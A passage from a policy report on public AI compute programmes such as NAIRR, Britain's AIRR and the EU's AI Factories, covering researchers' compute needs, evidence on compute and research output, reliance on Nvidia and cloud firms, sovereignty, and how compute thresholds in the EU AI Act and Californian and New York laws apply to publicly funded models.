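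Self-selection probably affected both surveys. Khandelwal and colleagues found respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, which may have attracted people with complaints about their hardware. About 60% were PhD students, who are unlikely to think first about hiring. CSET drew up a list of about 31,000 people who had published in leading venues or worked in industry. Its responses amount to less than 2% of that list. Researchers who hadn't published in leading venues because they lacked compute were less likely to be on it.

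Some researchers had already adapted to their limits. One CSET respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". If asked about a recent project, such a person would truthfully say that compute was not the main problem. The question therefore misses projects that researchers ruled out because of these limits.

The heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, particularly in academia. They may have chosen fields that need a lot of it, or come to want more after using a large machine. Gelles and colleagues warn that a general offer of compute could widen existing gaps, because heavy users would take it up fastest.

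One of Sastry and colleagues' arguments for public compute is that professors leave for industry to get access to hardware. Most academics in CSET's survey did not regard compute as a major reason to leave, although heavy users gave it more weight. Free GPUs may therefore do less than higher salaries to keep professors at universities.

### What researchers wanted from a national resource

In May 2024 an NSF workshop brought together AI researchers and supercomputing specialists to discuss what NAIRR should provide. Gil and Jha (2024) report in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* that everyone would need four to eight GPUs and many would need 100 or more. A typical respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey already had four. The shortage was therefore mainly of larger sets of GPUs, which few university departments can afford.

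Running 100 GPUs for a month takes 72,000 GPU-hours. This is about three times the minimum that Nvidia offered each NAIRR project, and more than the EU's Fast Lane allows. Someone who runs four GPUs all year gets 35,000 GPU-hours, more than many small public awards provide. A public machine is useful to that person mostly because it can supply many fast chips at once.

The participants cared about when they got compute as well as how much they got. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences with fixed deadlines, so waiting in a queue for compute can make them miss a chance to publish. In Hao and colleagues' survey, the median project lasted 123 days. NAIRR's three-month wait for a full-size award would take up almost three quarters of that time.

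Many groups prefer to own their machines for this reason, even though students then spend time repairing them and updating software. The participants wanted public programmes to approve broad research themes instead of detailed plans, because exploratory work often changes direction. They also wanted up-to-date software and guarantees about waiting times. The participants would probably use any new resource themselves, so they had an interest in asking for a lot, but several of these requests would cost much less than new chips.

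Access is also very uneven between universities. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents, a professor at an American liberal arts college, had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reports that one Harvard institute is expanding its cluster to 1,144 GPUs. By comparison, NAIRR's January list had 1,360 H100-class chips for the whole country.

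The best-funded departments seem to be pulling further ahead. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of American computing departments with PhD programmes recently rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a year, while spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. An award of 20,000 GPU-hours would matter far more to a department at the 25th percentile than to one at the 90th, provided its staff had time to apply.

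### Does more compute lead to more research?

The closest thing to an experiment comes from XSEDE, the NSF's former supercomputing programme. A committee recommended an amount of computing time for each project based on its needs, as if supply were unlimited. Demand always exceeded supply, so every quarter administrators used a formula to reduce the recommended amounts. Two projects with similar needs could therefore receive different amounts if they applied in different quarters.

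In *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, Boudou and McKeon (2024) used these cuts to study 711 projects. They found that 10% more computing time led to 15% more papers. Researchers who got more time also moved towards newer and less popular topics. Their papers received fewer citations but appeared in journals of similar quality, which suggests the work was less fashionable rather than worse.

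This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found such a weak link between hardware and citations. If extra compute leads researchers to study neglected subjects, citation counts won't capture much of its value. For independent research, a wider range of topics may be worth more than a few extra citations.

The 15% figure should not be applied directly to AI, because XSEDE mostly supported scientific simulation. Every project in the study received some time, so the results don't show how a researcher's first access to a large machine affects output. Output also rose faster than compute, which is surprising and could hardly continue as awards grew larger.

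Other studies compare universities with and without their own computers. Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026), in *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, studied the arrival of the first digital computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. Similar universities got their computers years apart, and some subjects had much more use for them than others. Aldighieri and Malpassi compared calculation-heavy subjects with the rest at universities that had a computer, then did the same at universities that didn't have one yet.

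Ten years after a computer arrived, calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences were producing about 15% more papers relative to other areas, and the papers received about 22% more citations. Scientists had often known how to solve a problem but could not carry out the calculations. Getting a first computer is a much bigger change than getting a larger compute allocation, but the study suggests that compute helps most where people already have good ideas they can't test. Aldighieri and Malpassi used NAIRR computing resources for some of their own work.

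More recent machines also seem to help some subjects more than others. Apon and Ngo (2014), in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities*, found that local supercomputers made universities more efficient at producing research in chemistry, civil engineering and physics, but not in computer science. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) gives the advantage in civil engineering as 35%. These results date from before most AI research depended on GPUs, so the computer science finding may no longer hold. Universities with supercomputers may also have had other advantages.

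*Powering Innovation* (Wang, Quang Huynh and Tang, 2026) reduced that problem by comparing changes over time at universities with and without access to high-performance computing. It too found a significant improvement in research efficiency.

### How to test the public programmes

No published study appears to have compared similar applicants who did and did not get computing time through NAIRR, AIRR or the AI Factories, or institutions before and after they gained access. The effect of these programmes on research must therefore still be inferred mostly from older machines and other fields.

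Official evaluations usually take a different approach. Herr (2025), in *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2*, estimated that Britain's academic supercomputer for scientific simulation returned £8.30 for every £1 of public money, with a plausible range of £4.60 to £24.10. Herr compared ARCHER2 with modelled scenarios in which Britain had no such machine or kept the previous one. About 87% of the estimated benefit came from the effect of academic research on the wider economy. Such a calculation can inform a budget decision, but it relies on assumptions about much of what a comparison of applicants would measure.

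Britain could run a much better test quite cheaply. In its 2026 AIRR call, UKRI put middle-tier proposals into a partial lottery. The winners and losers should be similar on average, so later differences would probably be due to the computing time. UKRI would need to follow the losers for several years and record whether they found compute elsewhere.

The main difficulty would be sample size. If the standard deviation of papers per project equalled the average, the study would need about 180 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% difference. The whole 2026 call could support at most 160 projects, and only some of those would have entered the lottery, so UKRI would probably have to combine several calls.

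NAIRR has supported over 800 projects, and its matching committee can reduce the compute time a project receives. If NSF has kept records of how much time reviewers thought each project needed, researchers could repeat Boudou and McKeon's method. The method would work only if the reductions depended on supply and not on the committee's view of a project's quality. The EU could compare applicants to its Large Scale route who scored just above and just below the cut-off, but it could not do this for Playground because places there are not awarded by competition.

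Studies of these programmes should also measure more than the number of papers. If the aim is scrutiny, useful outcomes include flaws that researchers found in widely used models and published results that they confirmed or overturned. For startups, survival, sales and later investment would be better measures.

### Research that needs machines and research that needs models

A university doesn't need a frontier-scale machine to do useful work on safety or interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents used their GPUs to analyse models. Many evaluations require only a set of questions and permission to send them to a model.

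Looking inside a large model takes more hardware, even for a small experiment. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it in memory would require 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting the memory needed for the experiment itself. That means connecting at least two ordinary eight-GPU servers, which would rule out such experiments for many of the 41% of respondents who could not connect servers. A small public award could solve this problem.

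Researchers need to train their own models to find out why a method works. For example, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that connects images with text, in 2021. Researchers at first credited much of its success to one part of its training method. Khandelwal and colleagues note that it took three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given that part too much credit.

Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of several older open models on different GPUs to see which experiments of this sort academics had enough compute to run. The billion-parameter Pythia-1B originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With better settings, four A100s could train it in 18 days, using less than half the original GPU time. Four H100s would take eight days, or about 770 GPU-hours. A British Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours is therefore enough to train about 13 versions of the model, which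 would allow a proper comparison of several training methods.

The table gives the approximate hardware needed for different kinds of research.

| Research | Compute | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model's answers | very little | the developer's permission, and often fees |
| Looking inside a trillion-parameter model | at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each | a copy of the model |
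| Training Pythia-1B once | 770 H100-hours | code and data, both public |
| Training Pythia-6.9B once | 6,100 H100-hours | code and data, both public |
| Repeating the Apertus run | 8.8 million GPU-hours | a large engineering team |
| Repeating a run of 10^26 FLOP | 69 million GPU-hours | code and data that companies rarely publish |

Public programmes can make the most difference in the middle of this range. Many departments struggle to provide a few thousand GPU-hours, which is a normal award on a public machine. Some important questions are harder to study with an award of that size. Gil and Jha list several that researchers can't answer by prompting or adapting existing models, such as which parts of the training data give a model the ability to reason. Experiments with small models may give the wrong answer, because some abilities and methods matter only at larger scale.

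For the largest models, compute is only one of the obstacles academics face. Stanford HAI reports that developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Even with exclusive use of JUPITER for four months, a university could not repeat most of those training runs, because it would not know exactly what to run.

Research on closed models depends more on developers' permission than on compute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats providing compute and giving outsiders access to models as separate problems. A researcher with a million GPU-hours still can't examine the inside of a closed model without its developer's permission, and with permission might need only a laptop to find a serious flaw. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend pairing public compute with outside audits and controlled access to companies'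 models. They would also give priority on public machines to research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety and models for less widely spoken languages.

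## Who supplies public compute, and whether it strengthens the incumbents

Nvidia chips provide about 94% of the capacity of the main public AI machines in the US, the EU and the UK. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) puts the company's share of the whole AI chip market at about 80%. When a government buys a supercomputer to widen access to AI, most of the money for chips therefore tends to go to the company that already dominates the market.

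Public compute can help some large AI companies while hurting others, because chip makers, cloud companies and model developers occupy separate layers of the industry. If a university trains a model on a state-owned machine with Nvidia chips instead of renting from Microsoft, Nvidia has sold some chips but Microsoft has lost a customer. If the university gets free credits for Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft gains a user who may later pay.

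### The critics' case

In October 2021, more than two years before the NAIRR pilot began, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study the social effects of technology, urged the federal task force designing NAIRR to recommend against shared research infrastructure. They argued that no institution independent of the large technology companies could build and maintain enough compute in the short or medium term, so the government would have to license it from those companies. They concluded that a programme meant to "democratize" AI would pay to expand those companies' infrastructure.

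They also expected the dependence to be more than financial. Cloud companies supply the software and working environments around their chips, and these influence which research people do and how they do it. Companies that gained power this way would be harder to regulate.

The two institutes were also suspicious of NAIRR's supporters. One supporter was a national commission on AI, which was led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It favoured partnerships with companies because they would avoid the start-up costs of a government data centre. Another supporter was John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), who had told *Science* that a government supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years.

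The institutes wanted the government to spend the money on scholarships and on neglected research into the harms of AI, including work by lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups. Much of this work needs little or no compute. That is a reasonable challenge to NAIRR as a means of scrutiny, but the institutes' proposal would not help researchers who lack the compute to study how models work.

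After the pilot's launch, AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, repeated the criticism in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024). In *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), AI Now raises similar questions about who decides how Europe spends its money. The Ada Lovelace Institute is more favourable in *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), but says that public compute needs to be part of a wider set of "market shaping" policies if the public is to benefit.

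The prediction about licensing has turned out mostly wrong for NAIRR. Universities and national laboratories run its federal machines, and cloud companies have mainly donated computing time. The government still pays Nvidia indirectly for the chips in those machines, but it doesn't pay Microsoft or Amazon to run the programme.

### What companies give to NAIRR

NSF lists 28 non-governmental contributors. They include non-profit organisations and small firms as well as the largest companies.

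| Contributor | Contribution | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing | chips and cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud credits, and access to models | cloud and models |
| Amazon | cloud credits and services for at least 20 research projects | cloud |
| Voltage Park | 1 million H100-hours | cloud |
| Cerebras | up to 4 exaFLOP/s on its own AI systems | chips |
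| Google | licences for its programming notebooks, data tools, competitions and model testing | cloud and models |
| OpenAI | up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and up to $250,000 for minority-serving institutions | models |
| Anthropic | access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change | models |
| Meta | collaboration with researchers who use its Llama models | models |

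The company and non-profit contributions with a stated dollar value total about $57 million, including $50 million from Nvidia and Microsoft. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reports that, before the pilot began, organisers expected federal agencies and private donors to provide similar amounts. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force Multiplier for AI Research Investments* puts federal funding at $30 million. On these figures, companies and non-profits supplied about two thirds of the pilot's stated value.

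The stated values of donated computing are high, though. If Nvidia's $24 million of computing was the roughly 1,000 node-months that FedTech reported, with eight chips to a node, it was valued at about $4 per GPU-hour. At $2 an hour, it would be worth about $12 million.

The donated share also depends on what one counts. Antypas, who directs NSF's office for research computing, counted 266 projects on agencies' resources and 172 on industry's by the end of March 2025. Projects on industry's resources therefore made up about 39% of the combined total, which counts some projects twice.

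Companies probably offered much more compute than the government in the first year, measured in FLOP. At 40% utilisation, Nvidia's node-months would have provided about 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the nodes contained H100s, while the time on federal machines that the pilot had assigned by August 2024 would have provided about 1.3 × 10^24. But the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause by September 2025, so the donated share must have fallen a long way.

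The critics worried that companies would gain too much influence by supplying the programme, but these pauses show that companies can also stop supplying it. If a company does, a team that has adapted its code to that company's cloud has to pay, move or abandon the project. Any of these could set a small laboratory back several months.

#### Conditions on the gifts

FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* reported that donors had tied some contributions to specific uses. Anthropic's was for climate change research, so researchers could not have used it to look for flaws in Claude. OpenAI's credits are much better suited to scrutiny, but the company decides how much free testing of its own models to support, and $1 million is a small amount for a programme with hundreds of projects.

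The conditions attached to compute can be benign. Cloud providers often ask researchers to publish their results in exchange for credits, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), an interview study of 14 open language-model projects. Public centres seek out model developers partly to test their own machines, which is how BLOOM came to France's Jean Zay supercomputer. In Poland, the SpeakLeash Foundation trained its Bielik models at the public centre Cyfronet.

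#### The case for donations

After the pilot's first year, Antypas called the partnership with companies "VERY advantageous" because it gave researchers a much richer choice of resources and expertise than a purely public programme could. About 80% of the partners' resources were in use. NSF was judging its own programme, but the argument has some merit, because in 2024 most of the federal capacity came from Summit, an old machine about to close, while companies could offer current chips immediately. Voltage Park's million hours alone exceed what the Illinois machines Delta and DeltaAI supply to NAIRR in a year.

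Some donors are also trying to weaken the incumbents. Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Voltage Park, a small cloud company, competes with Amazon and Microsoft. Giving researchers free access gives these companies a chance to show that their products work. In September 2026 NSF said that its new operations centre would strengthen the partnership model.

Private donations could give the government a reason to spend less. A bill that two members of Congress reintroduced in 2025 would make NAIRR permanent and let it accept private gifts, but sets no level of federal funding. Its sponsors said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure". In *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), the Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments among others, doubted that private donations could make up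 for missing public money. Without new funding, NSF would have to pay for NAIRR with money from its other programmes.

Commercial cloud credits cost about seven times as much as federal machines in continuous use, according to Stanford HAI's policy director, Russell Wald, in the institute's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). He thought NAIRR might have to rely on cloud companies at first but should move towards public clusters.

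This weakens the point about obsolescence that Etchemendy, Wald's colleague, made two years earlier. Given the sevenfold saving, if the government retired a machine after half its planned life, its computing would still cost less than a third as much as the cloud's, even if the purchase price were the entire cost. The saving shrinks when a machine stands idle, however, and cloud prices have changed since 2023.

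### Chips

Nvidia supplied the chips for JUPITER, Isambard-AI and most of the other large public machines. The main exceptions are LUMI, which uses AMD chips, and Dawn, which uses Intel chips. Together they provide about 3,200 of the public machines' 53,000 H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's 94% share is slightly inflated because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, at which LUMI's older AMD chips perform poorly. At 16-bit speed, Nvidia's share is about 90%. By either measure, governments appear to rely on Nvidia at least as heavily as private buyers do.

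CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, found the same "almost exclusive reliance" in the plans for AI gigafactories. It was particularly worried about CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A team that builds its tools around CUDA may have to rewrite part of them to use another company's hardware. A public programme that teaches thousands of students to use CUDA benefits Nvidia beyond the chip sales, since those students will probably prefer Nvidia's hardware later. CEPS recommends open-source software that works with other tools, as well as investment in computing that doesn't depend on graphics chips.

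The obvious way for governments to support the incumbents' rivals is to buy chips from several suppliers. LUMI shows that this can work, since the Allen Institute and Tilde both trained models on its AMD chips, but Silo AI found training there extremely expensive. If a government buys less familiar hardware to encourage competition, users have to spend more engineering time on it, and a startup with five employees may not have that time.

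Britain seems willing to accept this trade-off. Hazell reports that Dell built Zenith, the upgrade to Dawn, with AMD chips, and names Fractile and OLIX as British firms that could benefit from the government's £150 million commitment to buy inference chips. Unlike an ordinary purchase, such a commitment helps a chip company raise money before it has a finished product.

According to w.media, the European Commission also has letters of intent on the supply of AI hardware with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Letters of intent don't oblige anyone to buy from all three. Gigafactory operators can buy from suppliers in Europe and partner countries, and may reserve some purchases for European startups. The consortia will choose most of the hardware, and they have good commercial reasons to pick chips their customers already know how to use.

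### Clouds and gigafactories

The cloud layer is less concentrated than the chip layer, but *Now More Than Ever* estimates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft still control more than two thirds of a $600 billion market. A state-owned supercomputer takes some business away from them, while a government that rents capacity may give them more.

Britain plans to do both, because DSIT intends to rent some of AIRR's computing. If Amazon or Microsoft wins the contract, AIRR will become a customer of a company whose dominance public compute was supposed to reduce. But there are other possible suppliers. Hazell reports that the cloud company Nebius has committed about £1.7 billion to expanding its British capacity, and that BT and Nscale are building data centres at three BT sites. Renting from one of these would support a smaller cloud company, although probably one that uses Nvidia's chips.

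Copenhagen Economics (2025), a consultancy, argues that the supply of compute for generative AI is becoming more competitive, citing new specialist providers and some evidence of falling prices. If it is right, governments can rent compute without depending on the three largest cloud providers. But competition between cloud providers does not reduce dependence on Nvidia if they all buy its chips.

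Gigafactories give the private sector a larger role than machines such as JUPITER, whose hardware public bodies helped to buy. Industry-led consortia will own the gigafactory sites, and EuroHPC JU and 18 member states will jointly buy some of the computing time. When the five years of public purchases end, the public will have used the time it bought, while the consortia will still have their sites, power connections and customers.

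The owners would also have to find other customers for most of the capacity. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* points out that Europe has only one leading AI laboratory, Mistral, so a site can't easily rely on one large customer, as some American sites do. Mistral is also building its own infrastructure. The report recommends serving many smaller clients and offering them expert help and ready-made software, since private clouds already sell raw compute.

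If European demand is weak, an operator may be tempted to rent to large American developers, who can use more chips. Public money would then have reduced the financial risk of a site that mainly serves the incumbents. The contracts could limit this by reserving capacity for startups and researchers. In *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) raise the opposite possibility, that the sites become "cathedrals in the desert", with impressive hardware and too few users nearby.

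Some suppliers will compete with their own customers. Polytechnique Insights' *European AI gigafactories* reports that Nvidia and Microsoft have announced large AI sites of their own in Europe, including a $10 billion Microsoft project in Portugal. A European consortium could therefore buy chips from Nvidia and then compete for tenants against a project that Nvidia supports.

### Whether public demand can move the market

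The claim that public money entrenches the dominant firms would be much stronger if public programmes spent more. Even if NAIRR had received the $430 million a year that its task force wanted and spent it all on commercial clouds, this would have been about 0.07% of a $600 billion market. If the critics' fears had come true, taxpayers would have lost real money, but the effect on Amazon's accounts would have been tiny.

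Public programmes have far fewer chips than the largest companies. In 2024 CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* compared the pilot's 5,000 H100-equivalents with the purchases of individual companies. Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000 H100s, and Meta planned to buy over 350,000 by the end of the year. Today all the public machines together have about 1% of the capacity of the five largest private sites.

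Gigafactories would create more demand. Consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on computing equipment to qualify for all the EU's money. Spread over five years, that is about $6.7 billion a year, or roughly 2% of what DSIT says the large cloud companies committed for 2025.

Public purchases could in theory raise chip prices for everyone else, because chip factories can't expand quickly. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed for a year, and buyers want 1% fewer chips for every 1% rise in price. If governments add 2% to demand, the price will rise by about 2%. A startup that spends $1 million on compute would lose about $20,000 worth, while one that receives a free allocation could gain far more than that. Under these assumptions, public compute shifts a little purchasing power from firms without an allocation to firms with one, and Nvidia gets a slightly higher price.

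Governments are too small as customers to make Nvidia dominant or to end its dominance by buying from AMD. But a promise of £150 million, which would make little difference to Nvidia or Microsoft, could decide whether a young chip company reaches mass production.

Governments may have more influence through their ordinary spending on software and services, since a startup might well prefer a hospital contract to another 100,000 GPU-hours. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) argues that British policy has concentrated on supply, with £2 billion of investment, while public services still turn to established technology companies when they adopt AI. British AI firms therefore lack the large, reliable customers they need to grow. In ITPro's *Digital rights organizers warn UK is too reliant on big tech*, campaigners say the government's investment in British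 AI contradicts its spending on American cloud companies.

### When a foreign supplier withdraws

In June 2026 customers everywhere lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. Hazell, who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, explains that a US export order had banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff abroad, from using the models, and that the company withdrew them completely instead of trying to block only some users. British firms that had started building on Fable 5 lost it overnight. Hazell calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event".

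The event is a strong argument against relying on one foreign model, but a weaker argument for supercomputers. Isambard-AI could not have replaced Fable 5 on its own, because it would have needed a good model to run. It could have run an open model that someone had already downloaded. If a trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 chips, Isambard-AI could hold up to about 400 copies. That might keep some important public services going, but most of the machine's research would have to stop.

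The British company Cosine is trying to supply the missing model. With support from the Sovereign AI programme, it is training Lumen Sovereign, a coding model it aimed to deliver in late 2026. BT, Lloyds and BAE Systems are among the organisations helping to shape it. Given how far other models trained on public machines have trailed the frontier, Lumen Sovereign will probably be less capable than the model British firms lost, though a bank might still want it as a fallback.

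State ownership also protects data from legal demands on cloud providers. A House of Lords Library briefing cites a warning by Civo, a British cloud company, that US law lets American authorities request data held anywhere in the world by providers under US jurisdiction. Civo competes with American clouds and benefits from such worries, but Microsoft France's legal director also told the French Senate under oath in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

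A university that keeps its data on a publicly owned machine avoids this risk, but still depends on an American company for its next set of chips. The chips already installed in Bristol or Jülich would keep working under export controls, but the controls could prevent repairs and delay a replacement. Owning the hardware therefore gives a country several years to find another supplier, much longer than Anthropic's customers had. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia adds little protection against the US government, since both companies are American.

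### Publicly governed compute

Some advocates of public AI think the state should go beyond owning machines and give the people who use them a say in how they are run. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* develops this idea from the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for research on how communities manage shared resources. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that had long survived without private ownership or central government control, and identified eight principles they tended to share.

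The paper's author, Garrido-Merchán, applies these principles to AI. Public compute programmes do well on three of them:

- Monitoring, because it is easy to measure who uses how much compute.
- Recognition of the right to organise, because the programmes have a secure legal basis.
- Nesting, or organisation at several levels. EuroHPC is the clearest example, with national centres inside a European body.

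Public compute programmes do badly on collective choice, the principle that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. Officials decide who can apply to NAIRR and how it allocates time. Every supplier has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines, while users have no vote on the rules. NSF's new operations centre will gather researchers' views, but NSF will still make the decisions. EuroHPC divides power between governments and the EU and gives none to the startups and scientists who use its machines.

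These ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own qualitative judgements, and the paper does not test whether user control leads to better research. It does explain how public compute could give more people computing time "without being democratized", because the same few institutions would still decide what it was for.

Garrido-Merchán also argues that sharing one layer of AI is not enough. If a startup trains a model on a public machine and then keeps the model private, the public has paid for part of a private asset. NAIRR and the EU's first competition reduced this problem by requiring users to share their models or findings. Apertus went furthest, combining a public machine with a downloadable model and documented data. Stricter sharing rules would discourage startups that need to keep their models private to attract investors, so the best rule depends on whether a programme is meant to produce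 more competitors or more shared knowledge.

User control has drawbacks too. Meetings and elections take time, and the heaviest users have the strongest reason to take part. On NSF's general supercomputers, the top 10% of lead researchers accounted for nearly 80% of the computing. If they dominated the votes, they could write rules that favoured large, established projects over newcomers. Reserving seats for first-time users and small institutions would help prevent this. NSF could try it on NAIRR's allocation committee without buying more chips.

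## Which burdens of compute governance public compute can lift

Free computing time on a public machine makes up for a shortage of chips, or of money to rent them. The developer still has to document the model, test it, keep it secure and pay any fines. These burdens make little difference to most users of public compute at present, because the strictest rules apply only to models trained with more compute than they have used. Training Apertus took about two thirds of the compute at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and about a fifteenth of the amount that triggers the laws in California and New York.

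For a larger project, the remaining burden could be substantial. Suppose a consortium of universities needs 8.3 million GPU-hours, worth about $17 million at $2 an hour, and complying with the law would cost another $2 million. A public award of compute would cover the $17 million, but the consortium would still have to find $2 million in cash for lawyers and security staff.

Public compute can lift part of the burden of testing, since evaluating a model takes machine time. It also makes identity checks on people who rent a lot of cloud computing less of a burden, because a public operator already knows its users. Export controls are harder to offset. A public machine in Germany protects German researchers if chips become scarce, but a country that can't buy advanced chips can't put them in a public machine.

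### The laws in force

Two amounts of compute matter under the EU's AI Act. The lower one is 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission normally treats a model above this level as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name, must then:

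- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to firms that build on the model
- have a copyright policy
- publish a summary of the training data.

A 10^23 FLOP training run takes about 70,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. That is just above the limit for the EU's Fast Lane awards and well within the range of its Large Scale awards. Apertus, EuroLLM-22B, TildeOpen and Prelude 9B all took more compute to train.

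The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but none of the 11 changes listed in the unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* alters the 10^25 threshold.

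The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the maximum, so all providers with a turnover below €500 million face the same €15 million ceiling. That could exceed a small institute's annual budget, although fines must be proportionate.

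California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models starting at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the same developer. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they assessed each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

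A smaller developer above 10^26 FLOP has much less to do. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its languages and intended uses, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and within 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its civil penalties, up to $3 million for a repeated violation, apply only to large developers.

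The table shows how much public compute a project could use before each set of duties applies.

| Duties | Training compute | GPU-hours at 40% utilisation | Time on all of JUPITER | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 3 hours | generates language, images or video |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 12 days | provider can contest it |
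| California and New York, lighter duties | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 120 days | none |
| California and New York, full duties | 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 120 days | revenue above $500 million |

The American revenue test protects startups much better than it protects universities. Stanford takes in several billion dollars a year, almost none of it from selling AI, and SB 53 counts gross revenue from any source. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's law has no exemption for academic institutions. If Stanford trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it might therefore have the same duties as OpenAI, while a startup with $1 billion from investors and few sales would have only the lighter duties.

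SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, so in principle it combines new rules with new compute. But the law requires only that a group of experts design the cluster, and only if the state funds that work.

### How the EU treats research and open models

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows both exemptions in the amended text. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads the first exemption narrowly, as requiring science to be the only reason both for training the model and for using it.

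A university that trains a model, studies it and never releases it is therefore probably exempt. If the university's hospital starts using the model to advise patients, the exemption probably ends, because the Commission's definition of placing a model on the market includes internal use that is essential to a service for other people. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) gives companies a similar warning about models they keep in-house.

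Releasing a model for free usually brings it under the Act. The relevant definition covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university might argue that its release isn't commercial. Relying on this argument would be risky, since the same definition includes models supplied free of charge.

Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from keeping the technical documentation and appointing an EU representative, although they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the licence must allow commercial use. A developer who offers a free academic licence and sells a commercial one also loses the exemption.

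A winner of the EU's first AI competition could satisfy its terms by releasing its model for non-commercial use only, but would then not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. EuroHPC JU could avoid this by asking future winners to use a licence that meets the Act's definition of open source.

### A university consortium near the threshold

Suppose a European consortium trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 4.2 million GPU-hours, or a week on the whole of JUPITER. If the consortium releases the model openly, the rules for general-purpose models require little more than a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

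If the consortium doubles the training text, the run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the threshold. It needs about 8.3 million GPU-hours, less than the 12 million that the EU's rules for extreme-scale access seem to allow. One EU body could therefore grant a project enough computing time to make it subject to another EU body's strictest rules. Neither run would come close to the American threshold.

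Besides the main run, the Commission's guidelines count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating training text, even text that the developer later discards. They leave out failed experiments and tests of the finished model. If the smaller project used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP for generating examples and reinforcement learning, it would reach 10^25 without adding any parameters. The guidelines allow a 30% error in the estimate, so the consortium should leave some room below the threshold.

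The consortium would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It would probably know this when it planned the run, since it had to request the GPU-hours in advance.

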